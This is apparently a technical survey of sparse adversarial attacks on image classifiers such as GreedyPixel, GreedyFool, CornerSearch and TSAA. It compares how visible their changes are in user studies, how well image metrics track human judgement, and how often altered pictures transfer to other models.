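The attack on CIFAR-10 uses a κ of 0.4. Suppose a value of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, has horizontal neighbours of 0.4 and 0.6 and vertical neighbours of 0.3 and 0.7. The smaller standard deviation is 0.082, so σ is 0.29 and the value may change by up to about 0.057, or 15 of 255 levels. If both vertical neighbours were also 0.5, σ would be zero and the value could not change.

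Taking the smaller deviation limits changes along straight edges as well as in flat areas. Along the side of a building, colours vary sharply from left to right but hardly at all from top to bottom, so σ is close to zero. Croce and Hein consider changes along such edges easy to spot, so in their view not every edge is a good place to hide them. They also use the same λ for all three colours of a pixel, so that its brightness changes more than its hue.

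The black-box attack CornerSearch first tests changes to each pixel of the original picture, one pixel at a time, and ranks the results. It then tries random combinations of the 100 best changes, favouring the higher-ranked ones, and gradually increases the number of pixels until the label changes. Without the texture limits, it tests eight colours per pixel, and Croce and colleagues point out that the ranking alone then takes 401,408 queries on ImageNet. With the limits, it tests only a brighter and a darker version of each pixel, which reduces the ranking to 100,352 queries.

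The texture limits make CornerSearch much weaker. Without them, it reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.2% by changing up to 10 pixels to any colour. With them, accuracy was still 52.4% when it could change up to 100 pixels. A version of PGD under the same limits reduced accuracy further, to 27.6%, but it always changed all 100 pixels. CornerSearch usually stopped after a few, so here too the less successful attack made changes that were harder to spot.

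GreedyFool learns where changes are hard to see instead of using a fixed formula. Dong and colleagues train two networks against each other. A generator gives each pixel a distortion value between 0 and 1, and the training procedure adds random noise to the picture, with less noise where the value is high. A discriminator learns to distinguish the noisy picture from the original. The generator could fool the discriminator by setting every value to 1, which would remove all the noise, so a penalty pushes the values down. The generator therefore learns to give low values to pixels where noise is hard to detect.

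The attack uses this map in two greedy stages.

1. **Adding.** Compute the target's gradient and multiply it by a weight from the distortion map. The weight is 0 for the 30% of pixels with the highest distortion values, 1 for the lowest 25%, and in between for the rest. Select the best unselected pixels, update all selected pixels, and repeat until the label changes.
2. **Reducing.** Remove the smallest remaining change and rescale the others. If the label is still wrong at any allowed scale, keep the removal. Otherwise restore the change and try the next smallest.

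The second stage is a remedy for an earlier greedy choice that later choices have made unnecessary. GreedyPixel has no such stage.

Dong and colleagues tested each part of the attack on ImageNet, allowing changes of up to 10 levels. Every version of the attack succeeded on all pictures. To measure how detectable the changes were, they trained a neural network to separate altered pictures from clean ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

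| Version | Median pixels changed | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 188 | 75.65% |
| Adding and reducing | 161 | 75.35% |
| Adding with the distortion map | 243.5 | 68.50% |
| Both stages with the map | 222.5 | 67.90% |

The map makes the attack avoid some influential pixels, so the full version has to change 38% more pixels. The changes are still harder to detect. Reducing lowers the number of changed pixels but hardly affects detection, so the position of the changes seems to matter more here than their number.

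An unrelated black-box attack is also called *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). It uses differential evolution, a search that repeatedly combines and selects candidate solutions, to estimate how pixels affect the target model's confidence. It then builds the change greedily, using its own measure of visibility based on several features of human vision.

Dong and colleagues also varied how far their attack could move each colour value. Smaller changes required many more pixels but made detection harder.

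| Largest change, in levels | Median pixels changed | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 27 | 94.0% |
| 10 | 222.5 | 67.9% |
| 5 | 472 | 59.8% |
| 2.5 | 1,121 | 50.0% |

With a colour limit of 2.5 levels, the detector did no better than guessing, although the attack changed about 40 times as many pixels as it did with no limit.

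## What people notice

Dong and colleagues measured visibility with a trained network, which may detect some traces that people miss and fail to detect others that people see. Wang and colleagues instead showed altered pictures to 30 participants "with varying vision levels", who picked out the ones they could not tell from the originals.

### GreedyPixel's user study

Wang and colleagues started from 100 original pictures. The table gives their counts, out of 50 for each attack on each dataset, of pictures that passed as indistinguishable from the originals. The GreedyPixel figures are for the version without the target's gradient. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two attacks were equally hard to spot.

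| Limit on colour changes | Dataset | GreedyPixel | Other attack | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | CIFAR-10 | 47 | AutoAttack, 32 | 0.0004 |
| 4/255 | CIFAR-10 | 47 | MCG, 8 | below 0.0001 |
| 4/255 | ImageNet | 49 | AutoAttack, 38 | 0.002 |
| 4/255 | ImageNet | 49 | GFCS, 43 | 0.06 |
| none | CIFAR-10 | 4 | BruSLe, 0 | 0.12 |
| none | ImageNet | 20 | BruSLe, 2 | below 0.0001 |

Four of the six gaps are clearly larger than chance would produce. GreedyPixel's lead over GFCS is uncertain. If both attacks altered the same 50 originals, a paired test would be more suitable, and its p-value would be 0.03 if the one GreedyPixel picture that failed to pass also failed under GFCS, or 0.07 if it didn't. On CIFAR-10 with no limit on colours, the changes made by both GreedyPixel and BruSLe are easy to see, and the gap between the two attacks could be due to chance.

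GreedyPixel scored about the same when it had access to the target's gradient, with 46 on CIFAR-10 and 49 on ImageNet. That version had no failures, so the black-box version's high score on ImageNet is probably not due to its failures on hard pictures.

Wang and colleagues conclude that changes are easier to see on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. The clearest evidence is from GreedyPixel with no limit on colours, which scored 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. GreedyPixel visited about 4% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.2% in an ImageNet picture, so its changes covered much more of the CIFAR-10 image. AutoAttack scored 32 and 38, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

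Wang and colleagues do not say how they combined the answers of 30 people into one count, and the count depends heavily on the rule they used. Suppose each viewer has a 30% chance of spotting the change in any given picture. If a picture passes when most viewers miss the change, about 49 of 50 would pass. If the count is an average over viewers, it would be about 35. If all 30 viewers have to miss the change, almost certainly none would pass. A score of 49 could therefore mean that hardly anyone sees the changes, or that almost a third of viewers do.

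The paper also does not mention unaltered pictures as controls, which matter because people looking for changes sometimes see them where there are none. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people saw one picture at a time and answered whether it was original or modified. They called 91.5% of the clean pictures original, or about 46 out of 50. GreedyPixel's scores of 46 to 49 may therefore be as high as real photographs would get, but only controls in the same study could confirm that. BruSLe's low scores in that study at least show that the participants were not accepting every picture as unaltered.

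### Where the metrics and the viewers disagree

On CIFAR-10, SSIM ranks the study's six sets of pictures in the same order as the viewers did. LPIPS swaps only the two versions of GreedyPixel at 4/255, which were one picture apart. On ImageNet, the two metrics no longer closely match the viewers' ranking.

| Attack on ImageNet | SSIM | LPIPS | Passed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel, surrogate | about 1 | 0.0002 | 49 |
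| GreedyPixel, target's gradient | 0.997 | 0.0006 | 49 |
| GreedyPixel, any colour | 0.985 | 0.0232 | 20 |
| GFCS | 0.978 | 0.0229 | 43 |
| BruSLe | 0.977 | 0.0616 | 2 |
| AutoAttack | 0.955 | 0.0343 | 38 |

BruSLe has a better SSIM than AutoAttack and almost the same SSIM as GFCS, yet only 2 of its pictures passed, compared with 38 for AutoAttack and 43 for GFCS. BruSLe comes last on LPIPS, as it did with the viewers, but LPIPS is misleading for GreedyPixel with no limit on colours. That attack has about the same LPIPS as GFCS and a lower one than AutoAttack, although GFCS had more than twice as many pictures pass.

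In each of these cases, the metric understates how visible an attack is when it changes a few pixels by a large amount. Untouched areas raise the average SSIM, but a person needs to find only one odd dot to know that something is wrong. Croce and Hein show examples in which attacks gave a few pixels colours unlike their neighbours' or changed pixels on a plain background. The dots were easy to see, even in a version of the attack that also limited how much each colour could change.

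The number of changed pixels does not predict visibility either. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) had people adjust the strength of a pattern of changes until they could just notice it. Adjusting the strength does not alter how many pixels a pattern covers, and patterns covering vastly different numbers of pixels each had a strength at which people just noticed them. If people judged by the number of changed pixels, all of these patterns would have covered the same number. The paper argues similarly against three other measures: the sum of the changes, their Euclidean length, and the largest single change, which is what ε limits.

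### Faint noise over the whole picture

Larger studies have tested attacks that change most of the picture slightly, as AutoAttack does. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) recruited 330 people online to judge 224-by-224-pixel photographs of birds. After seeing two examples of clean and altered pictures, each participant judged 50 pictures, which showed ten birds in five versions, one clean and four attacked at ε = 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. This gave about 3,300 judgements per version.

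Participants in the bird study almost always missed the changes at 1/255. They spotted them more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255. In Wang and colleagues' study, 38 of the 50 ImageNet pictures that AutoAttack altered at 4/255 passed. That study's majority vote could explain part of the gap, because a picture would pass even if 14 of the 30 viewers noticed something. The bird study also made the task easier by showing the same photograph several times, which let people compare versions from memory.

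Redgrave and Czajka's results at 1/255 weaken the case that GreedyPixel is less visible than white-box attacks. In their tests, AutoAttack at this limit cut an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy on the bird photographs from 73.7% to 0.15%. An attacker who has the model's gradient can therefore choose a limit at which the attack nearly always works and people rarely notice. This is harder on CIFAR-10, where an undefended ResNet-18 still labelled 39.2% of pictures correctly at 1/255 and 6.5% at 2/255.

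People missed much larger changes in a more recent study, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that answer questions about images. The researchers showed people 25 altered and 25 clean pictures in random order and asked them to label each one.

| | ε = 16/255 | ε = 8/255 |
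|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures that viewers called altered | 42% | 27.4% |
| Clean pictures that viewers called altered | 2% | 6.9% |

In the second row, viewers flagged pictures altered at 8/255 only about 20 percentage points more often than clean ones, which shows why controls are useful. Even at 16/255 they missed most of the changes, whereas Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted most changes at a limit of 4/255.

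The two studies differ in their pictures, attacks and tasks, so no single cause explains the gap. But the pattern of the changes can greatly affect how visible they are, even at the same ε. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks at ε = 16/255, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered.

| Attack | Average change to a colour value, in levels | Share of pictures picked |
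|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | about 14 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | about 15 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | about 10 | 32% |
| M-Attack | about 8 | 30% |

SSA-CWA changed the colours slightly more than AnyAttack did, but people picked its pictures much less often. Zhao and colleagues told participants that exactly half of the 40 pictures were altered, when all of them were. Each person had to pick 20, so the shares picked for the four attacks average 50% however visible the changes are. The shares therefore rank the attacks but are not detection rates, and they cannot show that 70% of M-Attack's changes are invisible.

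### Fifteen metrics against human ratings

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is the most carefully controlled of these studies, with 346 participants. Three of the six attacks it tested change colours, and the other three use diffusion models to redraw part or all of the picture. Because it did not test pixel noise, the results give little evidence of how visible GreedyPixel's changes are, but they are a useful test of the metrics.

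Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered ImageNet pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fazlija and colleagues screened participants for colour blindness, checked that they understood the task, and mixed in six attention checks. Before the main task, participants saw hand-edited pictures instead of examples from the attacks, so they did not learn what any one attack looks like.

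Fazlija and colleagues also required evidence that the changes were invisible. A small study will often find no significant difference between real and altered pictures even when one exists. They therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered pictures are within 0.2 points of each other. All six attacks failed, and the closest averaged −0.52 for altered pictures and +0.59 for real ones. Wang and colleagues set no such margin for GreedyPixel. Even if the 50 verdicts were independent, a score of 49 out of 50 would be compatible with a true pass rate as low as 89%.

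Fazlija and colleagues computed 15 metrics, including SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR, for every altered picture. For each attack, they then measured the rank correlation between each metric and people's average ratings of the pictures. TOPIQ, which uses a neural network to score image quality, agreed best with people overall. Its correlation was 0.46 for an attack that shifts a picture's hue and saturation, but at most 0.27 for the other five attacks and slightly negative for one of them. SSIM had the lowest correlation of all 15 metrics on the hue attack, at 0.07.

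The correlations may be weak partly because the ratings are noisy. For NCF, which recolours regions of the picture, 61 people gave 3,050 ratings of 1,839 pictures, or fewer than two per picture. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, which limits how strongly any metric can correlate with them. But the small number of ratings can't fully explain the weak correlations, because the diffusion attack AdvPP had about ten ratings per picture and its best correlation was still only 0.10.

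Ranking pictures made by the same attack is also harder than telling a crude attack from a subtle one. In Wang and colleagues' study, the metrics did well on CIFAR-10 by doing the easier task. An earlier test was more favourable to the metrics. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) compared 15 image metrics with people's scores for adversarial images and found that slightly more than half performed well. The best was MAD ("most apparent distortion"), but it did not come first on any of the six attacks in Fazlija and colleagues' study. A metric that works for one kind of change may therefore fail on another, and nobody has run a test of this size on greedy pixel changes.

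### How the task changes the answer

Changes to a picture are easier to see when it is next to the original than when it is shown alone. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people viewed pairs of pictures with the original on the left. They scored each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw one that did not annoy them, and 3 if they saw one that did. The average was below 2 for limits of up to 8 levels and above 2.5 for 16 and 32. Changes that averaged below 2 could still have been visible, since an average of 1.5 could mean that half the viewers saw them.

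In a stricter version of the test, people judge only whether two pictures are identical. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), people saw two pictures one after the other and had up to ten seconds to answer. Some pairs were identical, so the researchers could correct for a tendency to answer "different". Every tenth trial used two obviously different pictures to check that people were paying attention. This method suits claims that an altered picture is indistinguishable from the original, but a person who sees a social media post or a street sign has no original to compare it with.

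Viewers in these studies also knew to look for changes, and some had seen examples, so people who have no reason to suspect an attack would probably notice less. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) first showed people an untouched face and a heavily altered one. Eleven people then judged each picture as altered, not altered or impossible to tell, and the most common answer became the verdict. For NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from queries, the verdicts were right 47% of the time when the limit on changes, ε, was 10 and 61% when it was 18. The larger limit also raised the attack's success rate from 76.0% to 98.6% and cut the number of queries from about 5,290 to 2,640.

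Changes that people don't notice can still affect how they see an image. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle changes made to mislead networks can also influence human perception.

Viewing time matters because people are more likely to notice a few changed pixels in a careful search than at a glance. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) showed each picture for two seconds on the same 27-inch monitor, then gave people ten seconds to rate it. Fazlija and colleagues' participants worked at their own pace and typically spent about six seconds on a picture. Wang and colleagues report neither a time limit nor how long people took.

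Display size is especially important for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. At its original size, a picture takes up less than a centimetre on an ordinary desktop screen, and a single changed pixel is a speck. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) enlarges every picture to 256 by 256 pixels without smoothing, so each original pixel becomes a block of 8 by 8. Smoothing would blend a changed pixel into its neighbours and make it harder to see. Wang and colleagues do not say how large their pictures were or how they enlarged them, so GreedyPixel's 47 out of 50 on CIFAR-10 could depend on the display as well as on the attack.

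## Transfer to other models

An altered picture may fool only one model, even if people don't notice the changes. Researchers use "transfer" to mean either showing a picture finished on one model to another, or using a surrogate model to guide queries to the target. GreedyPixel uses a surrogate only to guide its queries, so its success rate doesn't show whether a finished picture would fool a third model.

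### Pictures finished on ResNet-50

*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (November 2026) compares several attacks that change a limited share of the pixels. Each attack altered ImageNet pictures to fool an undefended ResNet-50, changing about 10% of the pixels (roughly 5,000) by at most 10/255. Ten other networks, five convolutional and five transformers, then classified the altered pictures. The success rate for each network counts only pictures that it labelled correctly before the attack.

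Attacks that follow ResNet-50's gradient separately for each image fooled that network almost every time but seldom fooled the others. These attacks include PGD₀, both versions of sparse PGD, Dong and colleagues' GreedyFool, and SparseFool, which finds a small set of changes by repeatedly approximating the network with a linear function. Of these, unprojected sparse PGD transferred best, averaging 20.27% success on the convolutional networks and 6.93% on the transformers.

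Trained generators did better. A generator is a neural network that learns from many pictures how to alter a new one. *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called TSAA.

1. An encoder compresses the picture into a shorter code.
2. A decoder turns the code into a colour change for every pixel, within the change limit.
3. A second decoder gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. TSAA changes the pixels whose number is above 0.5 and leaves the rest alone.

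Training minimises a sum of two main terms, L_adv + λ · L_sparse. L_adv falls as the source model's margin falls. L_sparse adds up the numbers from step 3, so a larger λ leads to fewer changed pixels. The cut-off at 0.5 has no useful gradient, so during training He and colleagues apply it to each pixel with a probability of one half and let the gradient flow through the other pixels. A third, smaller term pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1. The finished generator alters a picture in 6 milliseconds, while GreedyFool took about 20 seconds per picture to change a similar number of pixels.

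Two later generators build on this idea. EGS-TSSA changes the image only in areas with features important to the source model, and GPG learns colour changes that resemble those PGD makes for each class.

Nobody knows in advance which λ will lead to 10% of the pixels. Density feedback control, the method that the November 2026 paper introduces, adjusts λ after every pass through the training pictures. If ρ is the average share of pixels changed during that pass and ρ* is the desired share, the update is

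e = (ρ − ρ*) / ρ*

v ← (1 − c) · v + κ · e

λ ← max(0, λ + v)

Here κ scales the adjustments, and c controls how much of the previous adjustment v carries over. Suppose c is 1, so nothing carries over, and λ and κ are both 0.0001. If the generator changes 20% of the pixels when the target is 10%, e is 1 and λ doubles to 0.0002. If the share then falls to 5%, e is −0.5 and λ drops to 0.00015.

The table gives average success rates on each group of networks.

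| Attack | Average share of pixels changed | ResNet-50 (source) | Five convolutional networks | Five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 10.00% | 100.00% | 18.78% | 6.85% |
| Sparse PGD, projected | 9.99% | 99.95% | 14.46% | 5.65% |
| Sparse PGD, unprojected | 9.99% | 99.95% | 20.27% | 6.93% |
| SparseFool | 12.90% | 100.00% | 13.67% | 4.58% |
| GreedyFool | 12.72% | 100.00% | 15.60% | 5.91% |
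| TSAA | 10.86% | 75.41% | 25.23% | 7.48% |
| TSAA with feedback | 9.99% | 84.63% | 40.83% | 12.65% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.22% | 76.81% | 29.24% | 8.87% |
| EGS-TSSA with feedback | 10.89% | 87.54% | 29.54% | 8.47% |
| GPG | 11.69% | 80.67% | 32.99% | 9.08% |
| GPG with feedback | 10.82% | 83.12% | 42.09% | 13.45% |

Success rates differed widely between target models. TSAA with feedback succeeded on 75.33% of pictures against Wide ResNet-50, which is closely related to the source model, but on only 11.92% against Inception-v3. Feedback slightly lowered TSAA's success on Inception-v3 and VGG-16, so its gains came from other networks.

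Some of the improvement over TSAA may also come from testing against a weaker version of it. In the test by He and colleagues, TSAA fooled DenseNet-161 on 51.18% of pictures while changing 10.52% of the pixels. In the November 2026 test, the rate was only 28.71% with 10.86% of the pixels changed, and feedback raised it to 59.13%. GreedyFool's rate on the same network barely differs between the two papers (20.89% and 19.83%), so the newer copy of TSAA was probably less effective than the original.

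### When every picture must keep to the budget

A generator changes 10% of pixels on average over all pictures, so it can change more in difficult pictures and fewer in easy ones. More than 60% of the pictures from GPG and TSAA had over 10% of their pixels changed. PGD₀ and sparse PGD keep every picture within the 10% limit.

The ranking changes when a picture over the limit counts as a failure. The table gives averages over all ten target networks.

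| Attack | About 10% on average | At most 10% in every picture | At most 12% in every picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 12.8% | 12.8% | 13.7% |
| Sparse PGD, unprojected | 13.6% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| TSAA | 16.4% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| TSAA with feedback | 26.7% | 15.7% | 22.2% |
| GPG | 21.0% | 8.0% | 13.5% |
| GPG with feedback | 27.8% | 13.7% | 19.6% |

Without feedback, both generators do worse than the gradient attacks at the 10% limit. TSAA fell behind because only 37.4% of its pictures stayed within that limit. About 17% of those fooled a given target, close to the rate for all its pictures.

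With feedback, TSAA leads again. GPG's lead over sparse PGD at the 10% limit is only 0.14 percentage points, effectively a tie because the sparse PGD figure comes from a sample of 5,000 pictures. The limit is also harsh, since a picture with 10.1% of its pixels changed counts as a failure. An attacker could restore the least useful pixels until the picture met the limit, so the generators' real disadvantage is probably smaller.

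### Twenty pixels on CIFAR-10, and painted strokes

Zhong and Liu tested transfer between two undefended CIFAR-10 networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using attacks that could change up to 20 pixels to any colour. The gradient attack transferred better than Sparse-RS, the random search that uses only the model's scores.

| Attack | VGG11 on itself | VGG11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 on itself | ResNet-18 to VGG11 |
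|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 53.9% | 28.4% | 33.0% | 37.4% |
| Sparse PGD, projected | 58.0% | 43.9% | 50.8% | 48.0% |
| Sparse PGD, unprojected | 64.9% | 40.0% | 52.7% | 56.7% |

Sparse-RS was also less successful on the source networks, but this explains only part of the gap. Its transfer rate from VGG11 to ResNet-18 is about half its success rate on VGG11, compared with three-quarters for projected sparse PGD.

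The low rates on the source networks are puzzling because all three attacks reduced an undefended ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy with the same pixel budget in Zhong and Liu's main test. The transfer test may have used a much weaker version of each attack, so its results might not hold for images produced by a full-length search.

The visible strokes of STROKE transfer in a similar pattern to the sparse attacks on ImageNet. Gupta and colleagues painted strokes over about 2% of the picture and found moderate transfer between related convolutional networks and less between convolutional networks and transformers. They counted any change in the second network's label as a success. Some of these changes may come from covering part of the object, and a comparison with randomly painted strokes would show how many.

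They also tested whether the altered pictures still fooled a ResNet-50 after being photographed with a phone from 20 cm away, without tilt. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% on the digital files to 46% on the photographs. IMPACT, which uses irregular patches, had a lower success rate than STROKE on the digital files (85%) but a higher one on the photographs (52%).

### Why so few pictures transfer

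One likely cause of poor transfer is that many attacks stop just after the source model makes an error. Suppose the source model and a second model both start with a margin of 1.0, and any change lowers the second model's margin by half as much as the source's. An attack that stops when the source's margin is −0.05 has lowered that margin by 1.05 and the second model's by 0.525, to 0.475, so the second model still labels the image correctly. If the attack continues until the source's margin is −1.5, the second model's margin falls to −0.25, and it makes an error too.

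The GreedyFool results of He and colleagues fit this explanation. They made adversarial images using ResNet-50 with no limit on colour changes, initially stopping at the first error and then continuing until a wrong class led by 15 logits.

| GreedyFool stops | Pixels changed | Inception-v3 | VGG16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the first error | 0.22% | 2.52% | 8.88% | 1.80% |
| at a lead of 15 logits | 0.75% | 29.12% | 43.88% | 30.09% |

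The longer attack changed about three times as many pixels, and transfer rose by a factor of 5 to 17. This test can't separate the effect of the larger lead from the effect of the extra pixels. The number of pixels clearly matters for generators. With changes of up to 10 levels, TSAA pictures made on Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-50 32.82% of the time when 8% of the pixels were changed, 45.32% at 14% and 86.84% at 39%. Two generators that change almost every pixel reached 82% and 89%, so changing more than about 40% of the pixels seems to add little.

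Fooling the source model by a large margin does not guarantee transfer. Lindqvist (2021), in *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples*, tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest total change that causes an error. Between three undefended ImageNet networks, its images transferred only 6–17% of the time. Requiring a much larger margin on Inception-v3 increased the largest change to a colour value from about 1% of the full range to 14%, but transfer rose only from 17% to 22% on VGG19 and from 12% to 17% on ResNet-50.

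This result suggests another cause, which is that the changes are too specific to the source model. An attack that picks the pixels to which the source model is most sensitive will include some that matter only to that model, so the same pixels are likely to have less effect on a second model. The choice of colours can also be too specific, because a change that lowers the margin on one model may raise it on another.

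To test for this kind of overfitting, He and colleagues trained a separate TSAA generator for each test picture and compared these with the usual generator, which is trained on the whole ImageNet training set. Both kinds changed just under 0.5% of the pixels.

| Generator trained on | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one picture | 87.07% | 43.97% | 65.52% | 23.28% |
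| the full training set | 61.24% | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |

The generator trained on one picture was better at fooling the source network and worse at fooling every other network. This is good evidence of overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the positions or the colours of the changes contributed more to it.

EGS-TSSA tests the effect of position more directly by restricting where TSAA may change the picture. With feedback, limiting the changes to areas important to the source model raised the success rate on that model from 84.63% to 87.54%, but lowered it on the other convolutional networks from 40.83% to 29.54%. Without feedback, the same restriction raised transfer success from 25.23% to 29.24%. Choosing positions to suit the source therefore does not always hurt transfer, but it can remove much of the improvement in transfer that a better-trained generator would bring.

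Targeted attacks transfer even less often. He et al. trained TSAA on Inception-v3 to make it classify images as "vulture", with no limit on colour changes. The altered images fooled Inception-v3 34.28% of the time, but fooled each of the three other networks at most 0.40% of the time. With "bubble" as the target class, the rates on the other networks were 4–10%.

### GreedyPixel's finished pictures

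Wang and colleagues attack each target directly and do not report testing a finished GreedyPixel image on a third model. The November 2026 test does not include GreedyPixel.

GreedyPixel's pictures would probably transfer poorly, because the search normally stops at the first error and chooses every colour from the target's own scores. With a surrogate and a cap of 20,000 queries, a successful attack on ResNet-50 changes at most about 2% of the pixels on average, by four levels each. The closest published comparison is GreedyFool with a limit of 10 levels, also stopping at the first error. It changed 0.59% of the pixels on average in pictures made on ResNet-50, and these pictures fooled three other networks only 1.4–3.2% of the time. Their total squared change was at least as large as GreedyPixel's if most of the changed values reached the limit. The comparison is rough because GreedyFool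 follows the gradient and GreedyPixel does not.

Testing transfer would take only one query to the new model for each finished picture. The test should include pictures from a search that continues past the first error, as Wang and colleagues' searches did in their tests on defended models. Those pictures have lower margins on the target, so they might transfer better.

### Surrogate gradients checked by queries

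An attacker who can query the target can use a surrogate that is sometimes wrong. GFCS takes a step along the surrogate's gradient, reads the target's scores, and keeps the step only if it helps. If the gradient's direction fails, GFCS tries other directions derived from the surrogate. SimBA is similar but does not use a model to choose its directions.

SQBA also uses a surrogate's gradient to guide its search, but it checks progress using only the target's top label. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it therefore received much less information per query than GFCS and GreedyPixel. They list SQBA as a score-based attack, although the paper that introduced it calls it a "hard-label" attack in its title.

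Both attacks depend on the direction of the surrogate's gradient, while GreedyPixel takes only its pixel order from the surrogate.

### Attacks that make no queries

Wang and colleagues also tested three attacks that build the whole picture on the surrogate without querying the target. All three are designed to make the changes less specific to one model. DeCoWA warps the picture while computing gradients, GAA combines several gradients, and OPS simulates variations of the surrogate.

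The table gives success rates at ε = 4/255 on undefended targets. The last two columns are for attacks in which the surrogate was the target itself.

| Target | DeCoWA | OPS | GAA | SQBA | DeCoWA, target as surrogate | SQBA, target as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 12.2% | 13.0% | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8.0% | 16.1% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 94.9% | 99.6% |
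| ImageNet, ViT-Base | 3.8% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 78% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 36.6% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 50.1% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

As in the tests on defended models, these rates may include pictures that the target mislabels even without an attack. SQBA hardly improved on GAA, although it averaged more than 15,000 queries per picture on ResNet-50. GFCS succeeded about twice as often as either attack on ResNet-50, so access to the target's scores seems to help a great deal when the surrogate is a poor match.

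### Did the surrogate hold these attacks back?

All the surrogates in this comparison were adversarially trained, while the targets in the table were not. This could seriously weaken an attack that makes no queries. A surrogate trained to resist small changes is hard to fool at 4/255, so many of the pictures may not have fooled even the surrogate. Its gradient may also depend on different features from those an undefended network uses.

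Wang and colleagues blame a large discrepancy between surrogate and target, and use the last two columns to show that their copies of DeCoWA and SQBA work. But when the target is its own surrogate, the surrogate has the same design as the target and no adversarial training. Both differences disappear at once, so it's unclear from the high rates in those columns which one mattered more.

Other tests suggest that an ordinary surrogate would have helped. In Lindqvist's experiments, plain PGD pictures made on an undefended VGG19 fooled ResNet-50 31% of the time, compared with 8–20% for the three more elaborate attacks here. OPS succeeded on 96% of pictures in Dai and colleagues' tests. However, Lindqvist allowed changes twice as large as Wang and colleagues did, and Dai and colleagues allowed changes four times as large, so the surrogate can't account for the whole difference.

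DeCoWA's results on the three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models also suggest a mismatch. It succeeded on 9.9%, 9.0% and 13.4% of pictures, which is 2.1 to 3.5 percentage points above the models' usual error rates and about a quarter to three-tenths of the errors AutoAttack added at the same limit. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack succeeded on every picture and DeCoWA on fewer than a tenth. Pictures made on an adversarially trained surrogate may therefore transfer relatively better to other adversarially trained models, although a difference of two or three points is small for a sample of 1,000 pictures. A fairer test would use an undefended surrogate with a different design from the target and keep the change limit at 4/255.
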